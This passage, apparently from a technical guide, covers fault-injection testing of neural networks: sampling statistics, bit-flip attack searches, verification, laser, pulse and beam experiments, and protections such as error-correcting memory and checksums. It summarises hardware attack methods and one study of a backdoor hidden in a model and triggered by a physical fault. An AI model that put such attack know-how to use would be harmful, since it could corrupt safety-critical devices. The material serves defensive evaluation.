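| Equal halves | 8,300 | 8,300 | 0.03 points | 1.4 points |
| Best split for the whole model | 15,100 | 1,500 | 0.02 points | 3.3 points |

A single random sample would need about 180,000 injections to match the best split. But the tester must know the rates beforehand to find that split. Splitting the injections equally is nearly as good without that knowledge, and it gives a much more precise rate for the sensitive tensors, which helps the maker decide whether to protect them.

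The tester has to weight each group's rate by the group's size when combining them. The plain average of 0.01 and 60 per cent is 30 per cent, about 230 times the true rate. The road-scene study used 1,550 flips for each group of parameters, whatever its size, which gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence within each group. Its rates are suitable for comparing groups, but calculating an overall rate would require weighting them.

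*TreeFI* groups faults by stored value, because the effect of a bit flip in a floating-point number depends on the number. Bires and colleagues use a regression tree to find ranges of values in which flips have similar effects, then distribute the injections among those ranges. This needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier method. Grouping by value is less useful for integers, since flipping bit k changes any integer by 2ᵏ. For a quantised model, sensible groups are the weights of the first layer, the other weights, the high and low bits of the biases, and the scales and zero points.

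### When no critical fault turns up

The margin formula can fail when critical faults are rare. If the tester splits the injections equally, 8,300 go into the 8-bit weights and should produce an average of 0.83 critical outcomes. There is a 44 per cent chance of seeing none, in which case the formula gives a rate of zero with a margin of zero, even though the true rate is above zero.

The iterative method has the same weakness if a tester follows it literally. For a model with a true critical fault rate of 0.13 per cent, a first round of 670 injections has a 42 per cent chance of producing none. The calculated margin of error is then zero, which is below any target, so the campaign would stop.

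If n random injections produce no critical fault, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate of critical faults is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no critical fault is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is 0.036 per cent for the 8,300 injections and 1 in 100,000 for 300,000 injections. A single critical fault raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the campaign can still support a useful claim.

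The limit applies only to the faults from which the tester drew the sample. If the tester spreads 300,000 random flips over a model with 99.8 per cent of its bits in 8-bit tensors and the rest in 32-bit tensors, about 600 flips reach the 32-bit tensors. Even if none of the 600 were critical, the rate of critical faults in those tensors could be as high as 0.5 per cent.

Each injected fault counts as one trial, however many images are run with it. A tester who injects 300 faults and runs 1,000 images for each has performed 300,000 inferences but sampled only 300 faults. The result therefore supports a limit of 1 in 100 for the critical fault rate, not 1 in 100,000.

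A useful test report identifies the exact program and inputs and lists, for each group, the number of possible faults, the number injected and the number in each outcome class. A reader can use these figures to calculate the confidence interval and, with the chip's flip rate, convert the critical fault rate into FIT.

### Why attacks need a separate test

The critical fault rate is an average over all possible faults, so it is a suitable measure of the risk from cosmic rays, which flip bits at random, but not from attackers, who choose which bits to flip. If one bit in 100,000 is critical, a model with eight million bits has 80 critical ones, and an attacker who knows where they are needs to flip only one of them.

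Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find such bits. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives n (1 − e^(−3/b)) as the number of items to check in order to find at least one of b bad items among n with 95 per cent confidence, where e is here the base of natural logarithms. For the insulin pump with ten dangerous bits among eight million, the tester needs about 2.1 million injections, which may reveal only one of the ten. If only one bit is dangerous, the tester has to check 95 per cent of all the bits.

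In small models, the tester can try every bit. The 32-bit tensors of DS-CNN contain about 19,000 bits, hardly more than a standard random sample. Testing all 195,000 of the model's parameter bits would take about ten hours at the speed of the complete ResNet-20 campaign. Such a test shows the effect of every single-bit flip, but only on the chosen inputs. Combinations require a search because there are 19 billion possible pairs of flips, too many to test them all.

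In a search, the tester acts as the attacker and looks for the most damaging combination of bit flips, for example with the gradient method of Rakin and colleagues. The tester first decides how many bits the attacker can flip, where they may be and what result counts as success. Gradients are only a guide, because they can be noisy or vanish, as Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note. A program that uses integer arithmetic has no gradients because of its rounding, so the tester has to search on a floating-point copy and repeat the flips on the deployed program.

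Other methods make a random search more efficient. *ISimDL* (2023) uses importance sampling, which more often picks faults that are likely to cause errors. In one comparison, up to 60 per cent of its first hundred or so faults led to errors. An older targeted method reached about 80 per cent but covered only a fifth of the possible faults. These percentages measure how well the search works. Reporting them as the model's critical fault rate would overstate that rate, because the sample deliberately favours harmful faults.

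A search that finds a damaging set of bit flips proves that the tested program has a weakness, although an attacker may not be able to produce those flips on the device. Finding nothing proves much less, because damaging flips may lie in a tensor that the search left out, need one more bit than it allowed, or affect inputs that it did not use. For example, a search limited to 8-bit weights won't test the biases, however long it runs.

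The tester can make a negative result more convincing by running the same search on a version of the model with a known weakness, such as unprotected 32-bit biases. If the search quickly breaks that version but not the product's model, the result is some evidence that the product's model is more robust. If it breaks neither, the search is probably too weak. Because finding no attack after an hour is weak evidence, the report should also state how many combinations the tester tried.

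### Can a proof replace the search?

Formal verification tries to prove that no fault within a defined set can cause a wrong result. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for bit flips in a single parameter. Its tool, BFAVerifier, replaces the parameter with a range that includes every value a flip could produce, then calculates the range of possible outputs. If the right answer scores highest throughout that range, the parameter is safe. If not, the tool translates the problem into linear constraints with some integer variables and uses a standard solver to search for a proof or a counterexample.

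The group tested, among others, small networks that recommend manoeuvres to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each of the 165 tasks combined a network, a safety property and a limit of one, two or four flipped bits in the same parameter. The tool proved the property in 14 tasks, found a counterexample in 133 and exceeded the one-hour limit in 18. In these networks, the first stage alone had proved between 98.0 and 99.9 per cent of the parameters safe, depending on the property. Random fault injection would therefore have hit mostly harmless parameters, even though a single well-chosen fault could make the networks violate a safety property.

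The tool did better on networks that recognize handwritten digits. For a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 130,000 parameters, it proved 296 of 360 tasks, found counterexamples for 10 and ran out of time on 54. Each proof covers one digit image, in some tasks with slight variations of it, so it does not extend to all the images a product might receive. The networks also stored their biases in as few bits as their weights, and calculated in floating point. Zhang and colleagues say the method can accommodate 32-bit biases, though their experiments do not show how well, and they expect less precise results for convolutional networks, the type most common in cameras.

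Faults in several parameters at once are much harder to analyze. A model with 22,600 parameters has 255 million pairs, and Zhang and colleagues leave handling such combinations efficiently to future work. *NNV3* (2026), a paper on a general verification tool, cites a related method called ModelStar, which calculates the outputs a network can reach when its parameters change.

Verification is also harder in theory when the weights are uncertain. Verifiers for disturbed inputs treat the weights as constants, so they can describe a network with ReLU functions by linear constraints. If the weights are unknown too, the constraints contain products of two unknowns. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that checking a network with many uncertain parameters is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution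 in real numbers, even if each parameter can change only very slightly. Nobody can therefore convert the question into a reasonably small problem for today's verifiers, unless two classes of problems that mathematicians believe to be different are the same.

Wurm's theorem concerns the hardest cases, so it does not rule out proofs for particular small networks. It also does not establish how hard the problem is when only one parameter is faulty. For single bit flips, the tester can flip one bit at a time and run an ordinary verifier on each altered network. When Zhang and colleagues tested this method on samples of parameters from their 8-bit digit networks, it took 488 hours of GPU time, compared with 15 for the first stage of their own tool.

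An incomplete proof is still useful because it separates the parameters proven safe for the tested inputs from those not yet proven safe, which are usually far fewer. The tester can concentrate the search on this second group, and the maker can protect those parameters first.

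## Testing the finished device in the laboratory

The maker has to disturb the finished device to find out how it reacts. A simulated fault campaign predicts what a model does when particular bits are wrong, but not which bits a neutron or an electromagnetic pulse will change in a given product, or whether the disturbance will reach the stored weights. Real disturbances also hit instructions, the buses that carry data between memory and processor, and the logic that controls both.

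### What a simulation leaves out

Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* a fault that flipping bits in the stored parameters could not have caused. Their network stored its biases in 8 bits, which normally limits the harm a fault can do. But a fault in the instruction that sets up a bias made the program use a memory address in place of the bias. An address is a far larger number than any 8-bit bias, and in simulation this single error cut accuracy from 77 per cent to between 26 and 40 per cent, depending on the neuron.

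The effect of a fault also depends on the supporting software. When Gaine and colleagues skipped one instruction in the first layer, the layer stopped before running its remaining filters. In a simulation with a different software library, a similar skip made the network classify 98 of 100 pictures as "T-shirt". *ARMORY* (2021) presents a tool that simulates faults in compiled programs for ARM microcontrollers, and examines how compiler settings and the position of code in memory affect which faults an attacker can exploit. It reports many exploitable faults that engineers cannot control and easily miss when they read the code.

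Real faults are also unevenly spread. *Hardware Versus Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs* (2019) compared errors in memory running at too low a voltage with random bit flips injected by software. The two methods agreed well on how often programs masked the errors, and they gave similar results when only a few bits were wrong, but three of the test programs behaved quite differently under the two methods. In the undervolted memory, errors were more likely at higher addresses, so a model's exposure to errors on such a chip depends partly on where the compiler puts it.

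### Particle beams

At sea level, only about 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre in an hour, so a tester who waited for natural upsets would need thousands of devices or many years. Accelerators produce neutrons with a similar range of energies in much larger numbers. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used beams of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second in Britain and the United States. One hour in such a beam delivers as many neutrons as roughly 110,000 years at sea level. The experimenters kept the error rate below one per 1,000 program runs, because a device in normal use would almost never have two upsets in the same run.

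Testers express the result as a cross-section σ, which is the number of errors N divided by the fluence Φ, the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. Multiplying the cross-section by the natural flux gives the failure rate:

σ = N / Φ

FIT = σ × 13 × 10⁹

Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, counted 492 bit flips in a 262,144-bit memory after exposing it to 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre. These counts give a cross-section of 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm², which corresponds to about 54 FIT at sea level, or 217 FIT per megabit. This rate is between the 20 and 500 FIT per megabit assumed in earlier examples.

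A slower program is exposed to radiation for longer during each execution. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) therefore also reports the mean number of executions between failures, which is the mean time between failures divided by the program's running time. For example, a device that fails once in 1,000 hours and runs 100,000 inferences an hour completes 100 million inferences per failure. If a new version also fails once in 1,000 hours but takes twice as long per inference, it completes 50 million.

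Nijsink and colleagues also compared their beam test with a simulation. Their device ran a spiking network, in which neurons exchange brief pulses, and recognised handwritten digits with about 82 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed stable in 42 runs of 6,000 images each but dropped abruptly in two of six longer runs of 60,000 images each. The group then fed the measured flip rate into a simulation that corrupted only the memory holding the network's connections. Simulated accuracy mostly declined gradually, and the simulation did not reproduce the abrupt drops. They suspect that faults elsewhere on the chip caused those drops.

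A proton test published in September 2026 recorded a wrong answer that ordinary monitoring would have missed. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) irradiated a Linux board while it repeatedly classified ten small photographs. The board completed 8,300 inferences. Seven interruptions required anything from restarting a program to switching the power off and on, and two other events produced wrong answers without stopping the service.

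In the longer of these two events, the board returned 61 correct answers and then "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten photographs shows a bird. The program kept running at its usual speed, the system log contained no related message, and a memory test run just before the inferences had found no errors. The sequence ended only because the experiment reloaded the accelerator after every 100 inferences. In a product that reloads once a month, the error might have lasted much longer.

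All nine events occurred while the beam covered the main chip, the separate memory chip and part of the board. None occurred with a narrower beam aimed at the main chip, although that beam delivered slightly more particles while the board was working. The memory chip, which had no error correction, is an obvious possible cause, but the narrow-beam runs came first, when the board had absorbed less radiation, and this could also explain the difference. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes this as a general limit of beam tests, which represent real conditions better than simulation does but let testers observe few signals inside the chip and learn little about how a fault spreads.

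### Glitches, pulses and lasers

Security laboratories use other methods, which let them choose when the fault occurs and often where. *SoK*, a survey of fault injection (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimates equipment costs from retail prices. The table lists those estimates alongside what each method can reach.

| Method | Precision | Estimated equipment cost | What the test represents |
|---|---|---|---|
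| Particle beam | Random faults anywhere in the beam | Time at a specialised facility | Natural radiation |
| Voltage or clock glitch | Exact timing is possible, but the disturbance affects the whole chip | $50 to $600 | An attacker with a small budget |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A small area of the chip, usually more than one bit | $4,000 to over $10,000 | An attacker who can get close to the chip |
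| Laser | Down to a single bit | $500 to over $50,000 | A well-equipped attacker who can open the chip's package |

Professional benches cost more, and Gaine and colleagues put theirs at about €30,000 for electromagnetic pulses and €100,000 for the laser. Liu and colleagues also list success rates of 1.4 per cent for glitches, about 2 per cent for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100 per cent for lasers. These rates come from separate experiments on different targets, so they are a poor guide to a particular product. An evaluator can use the equipment costs when scoring an attack's potential, but has to measure the success rate on the device.

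Injecting a fault with an electromagnetic pulse costs far less than with a particle beam, so the method is also attractive for studying accidental faults, though not for estimating a soft error rate.

### Faults that only set bits to 1

Laser experiments at CEA-Leti and Mines Saint-Étienne, published in 2021 and 2023, showed that a laser can make a 0 in a microcontroller's flash read as 1, but not the reverse. When the processor reads a flash cell, a circuit compares the cell's current with a reference. In the chips the group tested, a high current means 1. The laser adds current, so it can only push a reading towards 1. In the 2021 tests, Dumont and colleagues could repeatedly set individual bits to 1, a fault they call a bit-set, but never managed to reset one to 0.

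The direction of a bit flip matters a lot for small weights. The weight 5 is 00000101 in binary, so a bit-set, which changes a 0 to a 1, can turn it into 69 or −123. The weight −5 is 11111011, so a bit-set can only change it to −1. Small negative numbers consist mostly of ones, so bit-sets can hardly damage them. The same holds for 32-bit biases. If positive and negative biases are equally common, about half of the most dangerous single-bit flips are impossible on a device where faults only set bits.

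CEA-Leti noted in 2024 that most research on attacks against stored parameters had looked at DRAM, where Rowhammer leaves lasting errors in scattered weak cells. A test designed for DRAM can overestimate the risk to a flash device by including flips from 1 to 0. It can also underestimate the risk, because a tester who tries only Rowhammer will find nothing on flash, and checking for altered memory contents will miss errors that exist only while the processor reads a weight.

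Memory layout also restricts which bits an attacker can change together. The ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller in the 2023 study reads flash in 32-bit words, each holding four 8-bit weights. With the laser in one position, Dumont and colleagues could reach the same bit in every fourth weight, so a quarter of the weights were vulnerable during one inference. A second laser spot raised that to half. The best attack in a simulation that allows any choice of bits may therefore be impossible on the chip. Setting the same bit in many weights is comparatively easy with a laser, but would be very hard with Rowhammer.

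Dumont and colleagues built these restrictions into their search. Their target was a small network with 620 parameters that recognised handwritten digits with 92 per cent accuracy. In simulation, they ranked the bits with the gradient method of Rakin and colleagues, discarded those that were already 1 or that the laser could not reach, and selected up to 20 of the rest. They then fired the laser only when the processor read a weight containing a selected bit.

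Five bit-sets induced by the laser lowered accuracy to 39 per cent over 100 inferences. Ten lowered it to 25 per cent, and further faults did not reduce it further. The measured curve almost matched the simulated one, though the laser did slightly more damage than predicted, perhaps because its spot also touched neighbouring cells. The agreement is encouraging, but the network was tiny, and the test program signalled to the laser when to fire. A real attacker would have to find the right moment without that signal.

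### One skipped instruction

Gaine and colleagues studied the program instead of the weights. They targeted another microcontroller, a Cortex-M4, running a network with 70,914 parameters that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. They disturbed one instruction per inference with electromagnetic pulses or a laser and compared the results with a simulation of the same fault.

The first layer of this network has 32 filters. Ending the layer after about half of them barely changed the accuracy, while ending it at the first filter made the network no more accurate than guessing. When the layer ended very early, the device often repeated its previous answer because the old results were still in memory. In an access control system, this might let in a person without permission right after someone who has it. A test that measures only the fall in average accuracy would record these cases as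 ordinary errors.

For faults in the biases, accuracy on the same 100 pictures was as follows:

| Method | Neuron 0 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Laser | 37% | 26% | 41% | 28% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 40% | 37% | 56% | 35% |

The laser results are within one percentage point of the simulation. The electromagnetic results differ by up to 16 points because the pulses altered the biases differently. The simulation overstated the accuracy loss from electromagnetic pulses in these four cases, but understated it in another test. Skipping part of the ReLU function lowered accuracy from 77 to 74 per cent in simulation and with the laser, but to 61 per cent with electromagnetic pulses, which sometimes also forced positive values to zero. Testers therefore need to recheck a fault model confirmed with one method before applying it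 to another.

### Electromagnetic experiments in 2026

In February 2026, *The Weight of a Bit* compared number formats on real hardware. The experimenters loaded pieces of four image classifiers into a 4-megabyte SRAM chip, fired one pulse at each piece, read the damaged data back and ran the network on a graphics card. They repeated this for 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and for 8-bit and 4-bit integers, which gave 352 damaged models.

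One pulse changed an average of 6 to 7.5 per cent of the bits, or at least two million bits in a full chip. Some rows of memory received the same value in every byte, and the pattern returned after restarts and on different days. Most simulations instead assume a single random bit flip.

Integer formats did better overall, but the location of the damage mattered just as much. In the 8-bit version of VGG-11, a large and older network, damage to a middle piece left accuracy practically unchanged at 68 per cent, while damage to the first piece reduced it to 0.15 per cent. The accuracy of the 8-bit ResNet-18 fell to between 0.07 and 6.4 per cent wherever the damage was. Because the networks ran on a separate, undisturbed computer, the study isolates the effect of the number format but cannot reveal crashes or skipped instructions.

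Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025) showed that electromagnetic pulses could cause repeatable wrong answers on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator. In experiments on this accelerator published in May 2026, Kučerák and colleagues disturbed the device that ran the model and measured how often each kind of failure occurred. They chose a sensitive position, fired one pulse per trial and classified 512 images, with 256 trials for each combination of network and timing.

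| Network | Time of the pulse | No change | Minor change | Collapse until reload | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Before inference | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Before inference | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Before inference | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

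A pulse fired while the device was idle, with the model already loaded, was about as likely to ruin later answers as one fired during an inference, so testing only during inference would miss this weakness. On the same chip, the two ResNets nearly always either kept their accuracy or lost almost all of it, while VGG-11 often lost a little. A test result for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another on the same accelerator.

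Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues showed in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (July 2026) that someone who tampers with a model before delivery can hide a behaviour in it that only a physical fault during inference will trigger. They demonstrated this on a Cortex-M4, where the model behaved normally without the fault.

### From the device to the simulation and back

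The microcontroller experiments suggest a way to combine the two kinds of test. A tester first measures which faults occur in the device, using data or a program simple enough to reveal every change. Gaine and colleagues used a short program that counts down in two registers, and *The Weight of a Bit* filled a memory with random bytes and checked them for changes afterwards. The measurements should establish whether bits change in one or both directions, how many change together, how long the errors last and whether the processor skips instructions.

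The tester uses these findings as the fault model for a simulation of the product's own program. The simulation can search thousands or millions of possible faults on a large set of inputs, which would take far too long on a laboratory bench. The tester then tries to reproduce the worst faults on the device. For a face-recognition camera, there might be a few dozen of these, including the most damaging bit-sets, a skipped bias and an interrupted first layer.

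Some of the candidates should be faults that were harmless in simulation. If any of them are harmful on the device, the fault model is incomplete, and the tester has to extend it and search again. Without these checks, the hardware test can only confirm dangers the simulation already predicted. The abrupt drops in the neutron beam and the unexpected zeros after electromagnetic pulses are the kind of disagreement between simulation and device to look for.

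This approach requires access to the device's internal state. On the microcontrollers, the experimenters could read registers and knew every instruction. The Neural Compute Stick has no documented way to read its internal state, so Kučerák and colleagues could not determine whether a collapse came from damaged weights, instructions or settings. In 12 of the 22 collapses they recorded in full, the network gave the same answer to every image, and in the other ten its answers were still spread across several hundred classes. A simulation could imitate both patterns without reproducing their cause. The maker of a product that uses such a closed accelerator must rely more on physical tests or get the information from the chip's manufacturer.

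### Repeatability and crashes

Dumont and colleagues found their bit-sets perfectly repeatable on a single neuron. The effects of electromagnetic pulses are less repeatable. Kučerák and colleagues ran the same 64-pulse test on two days and counted ten collapses and one device failure each day. The match is partly luck, since two such collapse counts would usually differ by three or four by chance. Near the lowest voltage that causes faults, small changes in the probe's height also changed the results.

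The position of the pulse can affect the results more than the day of the test. In a scan of 2,750 random positions with the device idle, only three pulses clearly caused a collapse, or about 0.1 per cent. At the sensitive position in the table, between 18 and 29 per cent did. Only the second figure describes what an attacker who has studied the device can achieve. On the Cortex-M4, the area where electromagnetic pulses made the processor skip an instruction covered about one eight-hundredth of the chip, so a coarse scan could easily have missed it and made the chip look resistant.

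The share of altered results depends on whether the tester includes trials in which the device crashed. In 256 trials with the pulse during inference, VGG-11 gave altered results in 89 and the device crashed in 103. Altered results therefore made up 35 per cent of all trials, but 58 per cent of the 153 that were completed. Gaine and colleagues let some crashes count as lost accuracy, which made two of the filters look more important than they were. If crashes are listed separately, readers can calculate either share.

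Lost records can also distort a result. Memon and colleagues had records of the answers for only 62 of the 83 completed blocks of inferences. In one run, the eight blocks without records were exactly those in which the chip had reported corrected memory errors. If those blocks also contained more wrong answers, the measured rate is too low. Kučerák and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no equally long series without pulses, which would have shown how often the device malfunctions by itself.

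### From one board to another

Kučerák and colleagues tested one Neural Compute Stick, and Memon and colleagues tested one board. Applying more pulses makes the figures for the tested unit more precise but doesn't measure differences between units. Manufacturing variation can shift the sensitive positions and the pulse strength needed to cause a fault. Kučerák and colleagues expect the four kinds of failure to carry over to other units better than the exact positions or voltages, and they treat the ranking of the three networks as a hypothesis.

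A maker can test several samples, ideally from different production batches. Even if ten randomly chosen devices all withstand an attack, up to 26 per cent of production could still be vulnerable, at 95 per cent confidence. A successful attack on one sample is much more informative, because it proves that the design allows the attack. The tester can then check how much the attack must be adjusted to work on the next sample.

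Results carry over less well to a different chip, even one from the same family. Dumont and colleagues consider the microcontroller's complexity a bigger obstacle than the network's size, since an evaluator has to work out how each new chip arranges its flash. They name the Cortex-M4 and Cortex-M7 as the next targets. A change of memory supplier requires new measurements on the device, because the fault model may change. After a model update or a new compiler version on the same chip, the maker can probably keep the fault model, but has to repeat the simulated search and confirm the new worst candidates on the hardware.

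## Testing the protective measures

A maker who adds protection after finding harmful faults has to test the protected device again. A measure's diagnostic coverage counts only dangerous faults, so for a neural network it can differ greatly from the share of all faults that the measure catches. In the earlier example of a quantised model, 99.8 per cent of the bits were in 8-bit weights, but about 92 per cent of the critical flips were in the 32-bit tensors. A code that corrects every flip in the 8-bit weights therefore corrects 99.8 per cent of random flips but has a diagnostic coverage of only about 8 per cent.

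### Error-correcting memory

The most common error-correcting code, SECDED, adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, so it needs an eighth more memory. On each read, the hardware can correct one wrong bit or detect two. Three or more wrong bits can look like a single error, and the hardware may then flip a correct bit. Parity needs only one extra bit per word, but it detects only odd numbers of flips and corrects none.

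Error-correcting memory works very well against isolated random bit flips because it protects everything the memory holds, including biases and program code. It doesn't cover the processor's registers and logic, and bursts of flips can defeat it. Ma and Bloom simulated particle strikes, a third of which flipped several bits, and measured how long a device could run before it had to reload a clean copy of its model. SECDED, a common error-correcting code, extended that time by a median factor of 1.62 if the device could tolerate a 5 per cent larger prediction error, but by a factor of only 1.07 if it could tolerate a 50 per cent larger error.

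Their own method reached 2.04 and 1.96. It trains the network so that its weights follow a regular pattern, and at run time it replaces values that break the pattern with values reconstructed from the others. This needs no spare copies, but it adds arithmetic to every inference. The biases in these tests had 8 bits and the scales were exempt from faults, so the results provide little information about models with exposed 32-bit tensors.

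*SANAI* avoids using extra memory by storing the check bits in the least significant bits of weights that matter little. In a chip design, the checking circuit used 0.41 per cent of the area and 0.63 per cent of the power. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12 per cent of bits wrong. In the tests, however, errors were assumed to occur only in the protected layers and not in the weights that carry the check bits, so an evaluator should inject errors into both.

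### Checksums over stored weights

A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. The device stores it when the model is known to be correct, recalculates it later and compares the two. A mismatch reveals an error but doesn't repair it, so the device has to reload the data or stop.

Suppose a face-recognition camera runs 20 inferences per second and verifies a checksum for each layer once per second. If a bit in a stored weight flips at a random moment and stays wrong, the next check finds the error after half a second on average. By then, the camera has used the wrong weight in an average of 10 inferences, and at most 20. Without checks, a camera that restarts once a month would keep the error for 15 days on average, or about 26 million inferences.

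The check is much weaker against a disturbance that ends before the next check. If the weight is wrong for 0.3 seconds, six inferences use the wrong value, and there is a 70 per cent chance that no check runs in that time. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the checks by starting just after one and stopping just before the next. Doing this every second could affect 19 of every 20 inferences without causing a mismatch.

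Checking a small model more often takes little processor time. The parameters of the speech-command network DS-CNN occupy about 24 kilobytes. If a checksum takes ten clock cycles per byte, a 160-megahertz processor needs 1.5 milliseconds to check them all. One check per second uses 0.15 per cent of the processor's time, and a check before every inference uses 3 per cent at 20 inferences per second. Even then, a laser pulse could alter a weight after the check, when the processor reads it again for the calculation.

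*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) checks the same copy of the weights that the processor then uses. It adds up a group of 8-bit weights and keeps two bits of the sum as a signature. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the sum by 128, which always changes the signature. If the signature has changed, the device sets the whole group to zero, which does limited harm because most weights are small.

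Flipping ten chosen bits in the weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.18 per cent. Setting the affected groups of weights to zero brought accuracy back to 60.7 per cent with groups of 512 weights, and to 66.3 per cent with groups of 128, which need more storage. With groups of 512, the signatures used to detect the flips took up 5.6 kilobytes, and inference took 1.8 per cent longer on simulated ARM Cortex-M4F cores. A standard checksum, CRC, needed 36.4 kilobytes and made inference almost 10 per cent longer.

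### Limits on activation values

Range restriction takes the largest and smallest activations that each layer produces in normal operation as limits, and resets any value outside them at run time. In 2021, Geissler and colleagues used this method in an early attempt to build a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe) for hardware faults. They set out to show that the limits detect harmful faults, that resetting the values repairs most of the damage, and that the remaining errors are no more dangerous than before.

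The tests covered three image classifiers using 32-bit floating-point numbers. For single faults in the weights, checking values against the limits detected between 98.9 and 99.7 per cent of the silent errors, with almost no false alarms. Ten simultaneous weight faults caused the unprotected networks to misclassify at least half the images. Setting the excessive values to zero reduced this share to about 1 per cent or less, while lowering them to the limit was much less effective for two of the three networks. In a traffic-camera test, the most frequent dangerous error was labelling a pedestrian as a car, and setting excessive values to zero prevented over 99 per cent of these cases.

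The results are so good because nearly all the harmful weight faults were flips of the top exponent bit. Any sensible limit catches these flips, but they cannot occur in an 8-bit weight. *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications* (Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues) calls range restriction ineffective for 8-bit networks, because their normal activations already fill the whole range. The safety case also assumed that a backup system or an emergency stop would handle results such as infinity. A maker of an 8-bit product can reuse the structure of the argument but needs new evidence.

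Later work extended the method to other networks. *Global Clipper* (2024) added limits inside the attention blocks of transformer-based object detectors. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) replaced simple limits with statistics on how activations are distributed. Two to four of these statistics, taken from two or three layers, detected about 96 per cent or more of the harmful errors, with as little as 0.3 per cent extra computation. These models also used 32-bit floating-point numbers.

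Limiting activations can also affect normal operation. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that a tuned threshold may lie below activations that occur without any fault. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues replaced ReLU with two functions with bounded outputs. Bit flips caused fewer errors, even after quantisation, but a score that gives more weight to rare classes fell from 88 to 81 per cent. One of the functions also slowed inference greatly because the accelerator could not calculate it.

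### Checks inside the multiplication

Checks on stored weights miss errors that arise during the calculation. A layer multiplies a matrix of weights by a list of inputs, and the result can be checked by calculating the sum of the outputs a second way, from the column sums of the matrix. For example, if the rows of the matrix are (2, 3) and (4, 1) and the inputs are 5 and 6, the outputs are 28 and 26, which add up to 54. The column sums are 6 and 4, and 6 × 5 + 4 × 6 is also 54. If a fault changes an output or a weight, the two totals usually differ.

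The developer can calculate the column sums in advance, so the check adds little work. The steps after the multiplication, such as rounding and limiting the result, can't be checked this way, so Sharif and colleagues run them twice. They flipped random bits in the registers of a simulated microcontroller, 200,000 times for each version of four small networks.

| Network | Silent errors, unprotected | Silent errors, protected | Extra run time | Extra run time with earlier methods |
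|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 35.5% | 0.19% | 11% | 136% |
| Spoken wake word | 17.5% | 0.03% | 24% | 45% |
| Visual wake word | 13.7% | 0.18% | 25% | 49% |
| Image classification | 27.8% | 0.07% | 14% | 17% |

The protection had a diagnostic coverage of 99.8 per cent for the spoken wake word. It needed less than 5 per cent more memory. Sharif and colleagues counted any change in the output as an error, and scaled the error rates by run time because slower programs are exposed to faults for longer. Without this correction, slow protection looks better than it is.

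The experiment didn't include flips in stored parameters. The column sums would reveal most wrong weights, but not wrong biases, which are added after the multiplication. Running the later steps twice doesn't reveal a wrong stored bias either, because both runs use it and give the same result. The biases therefore need their own checksum.

In specialised chips, such checks can add even less overhead. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) checks an entire attention layer at once, adding 5.3 per cent to chip area and less than 1.9 per cent to energy use. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) has a processor recheck only the 30 per cent of neurons with the largest contributions. This shortens the accelerator's pause from 530 to 170 microseconds, but an attacker who knows the selection could target the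 other 70 per cent.

### Duplicated and triplicated computation

If two circuits perform the same calculation and their results differ, the device can detect a fault but can't determine which result is right, so it has to repeat the calculation. With three circuits, it can use the majority result immediately. Neither arrangement helps if all the circuits read the same corrupted weight, so designers combine them with error-correcting memory.

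Wiese, Item and colleagues (2025) simulated a million faults in each of three versions of a small accelerator in *RedMulE-FT*. In the unprotected version, 7.1 per cent caused a wrong result or a hang. Duplicating the calculation within the existing circuits and adding checks reduced this to 0.65 per cent and increased the chip area by 2.3 per cent. When the designers also protected the control logic, no fault caused an error, but the area grew by 25.2 per cent. Both protected versions run at half speed, and about one fault in eight forced them to repeat the calculation.

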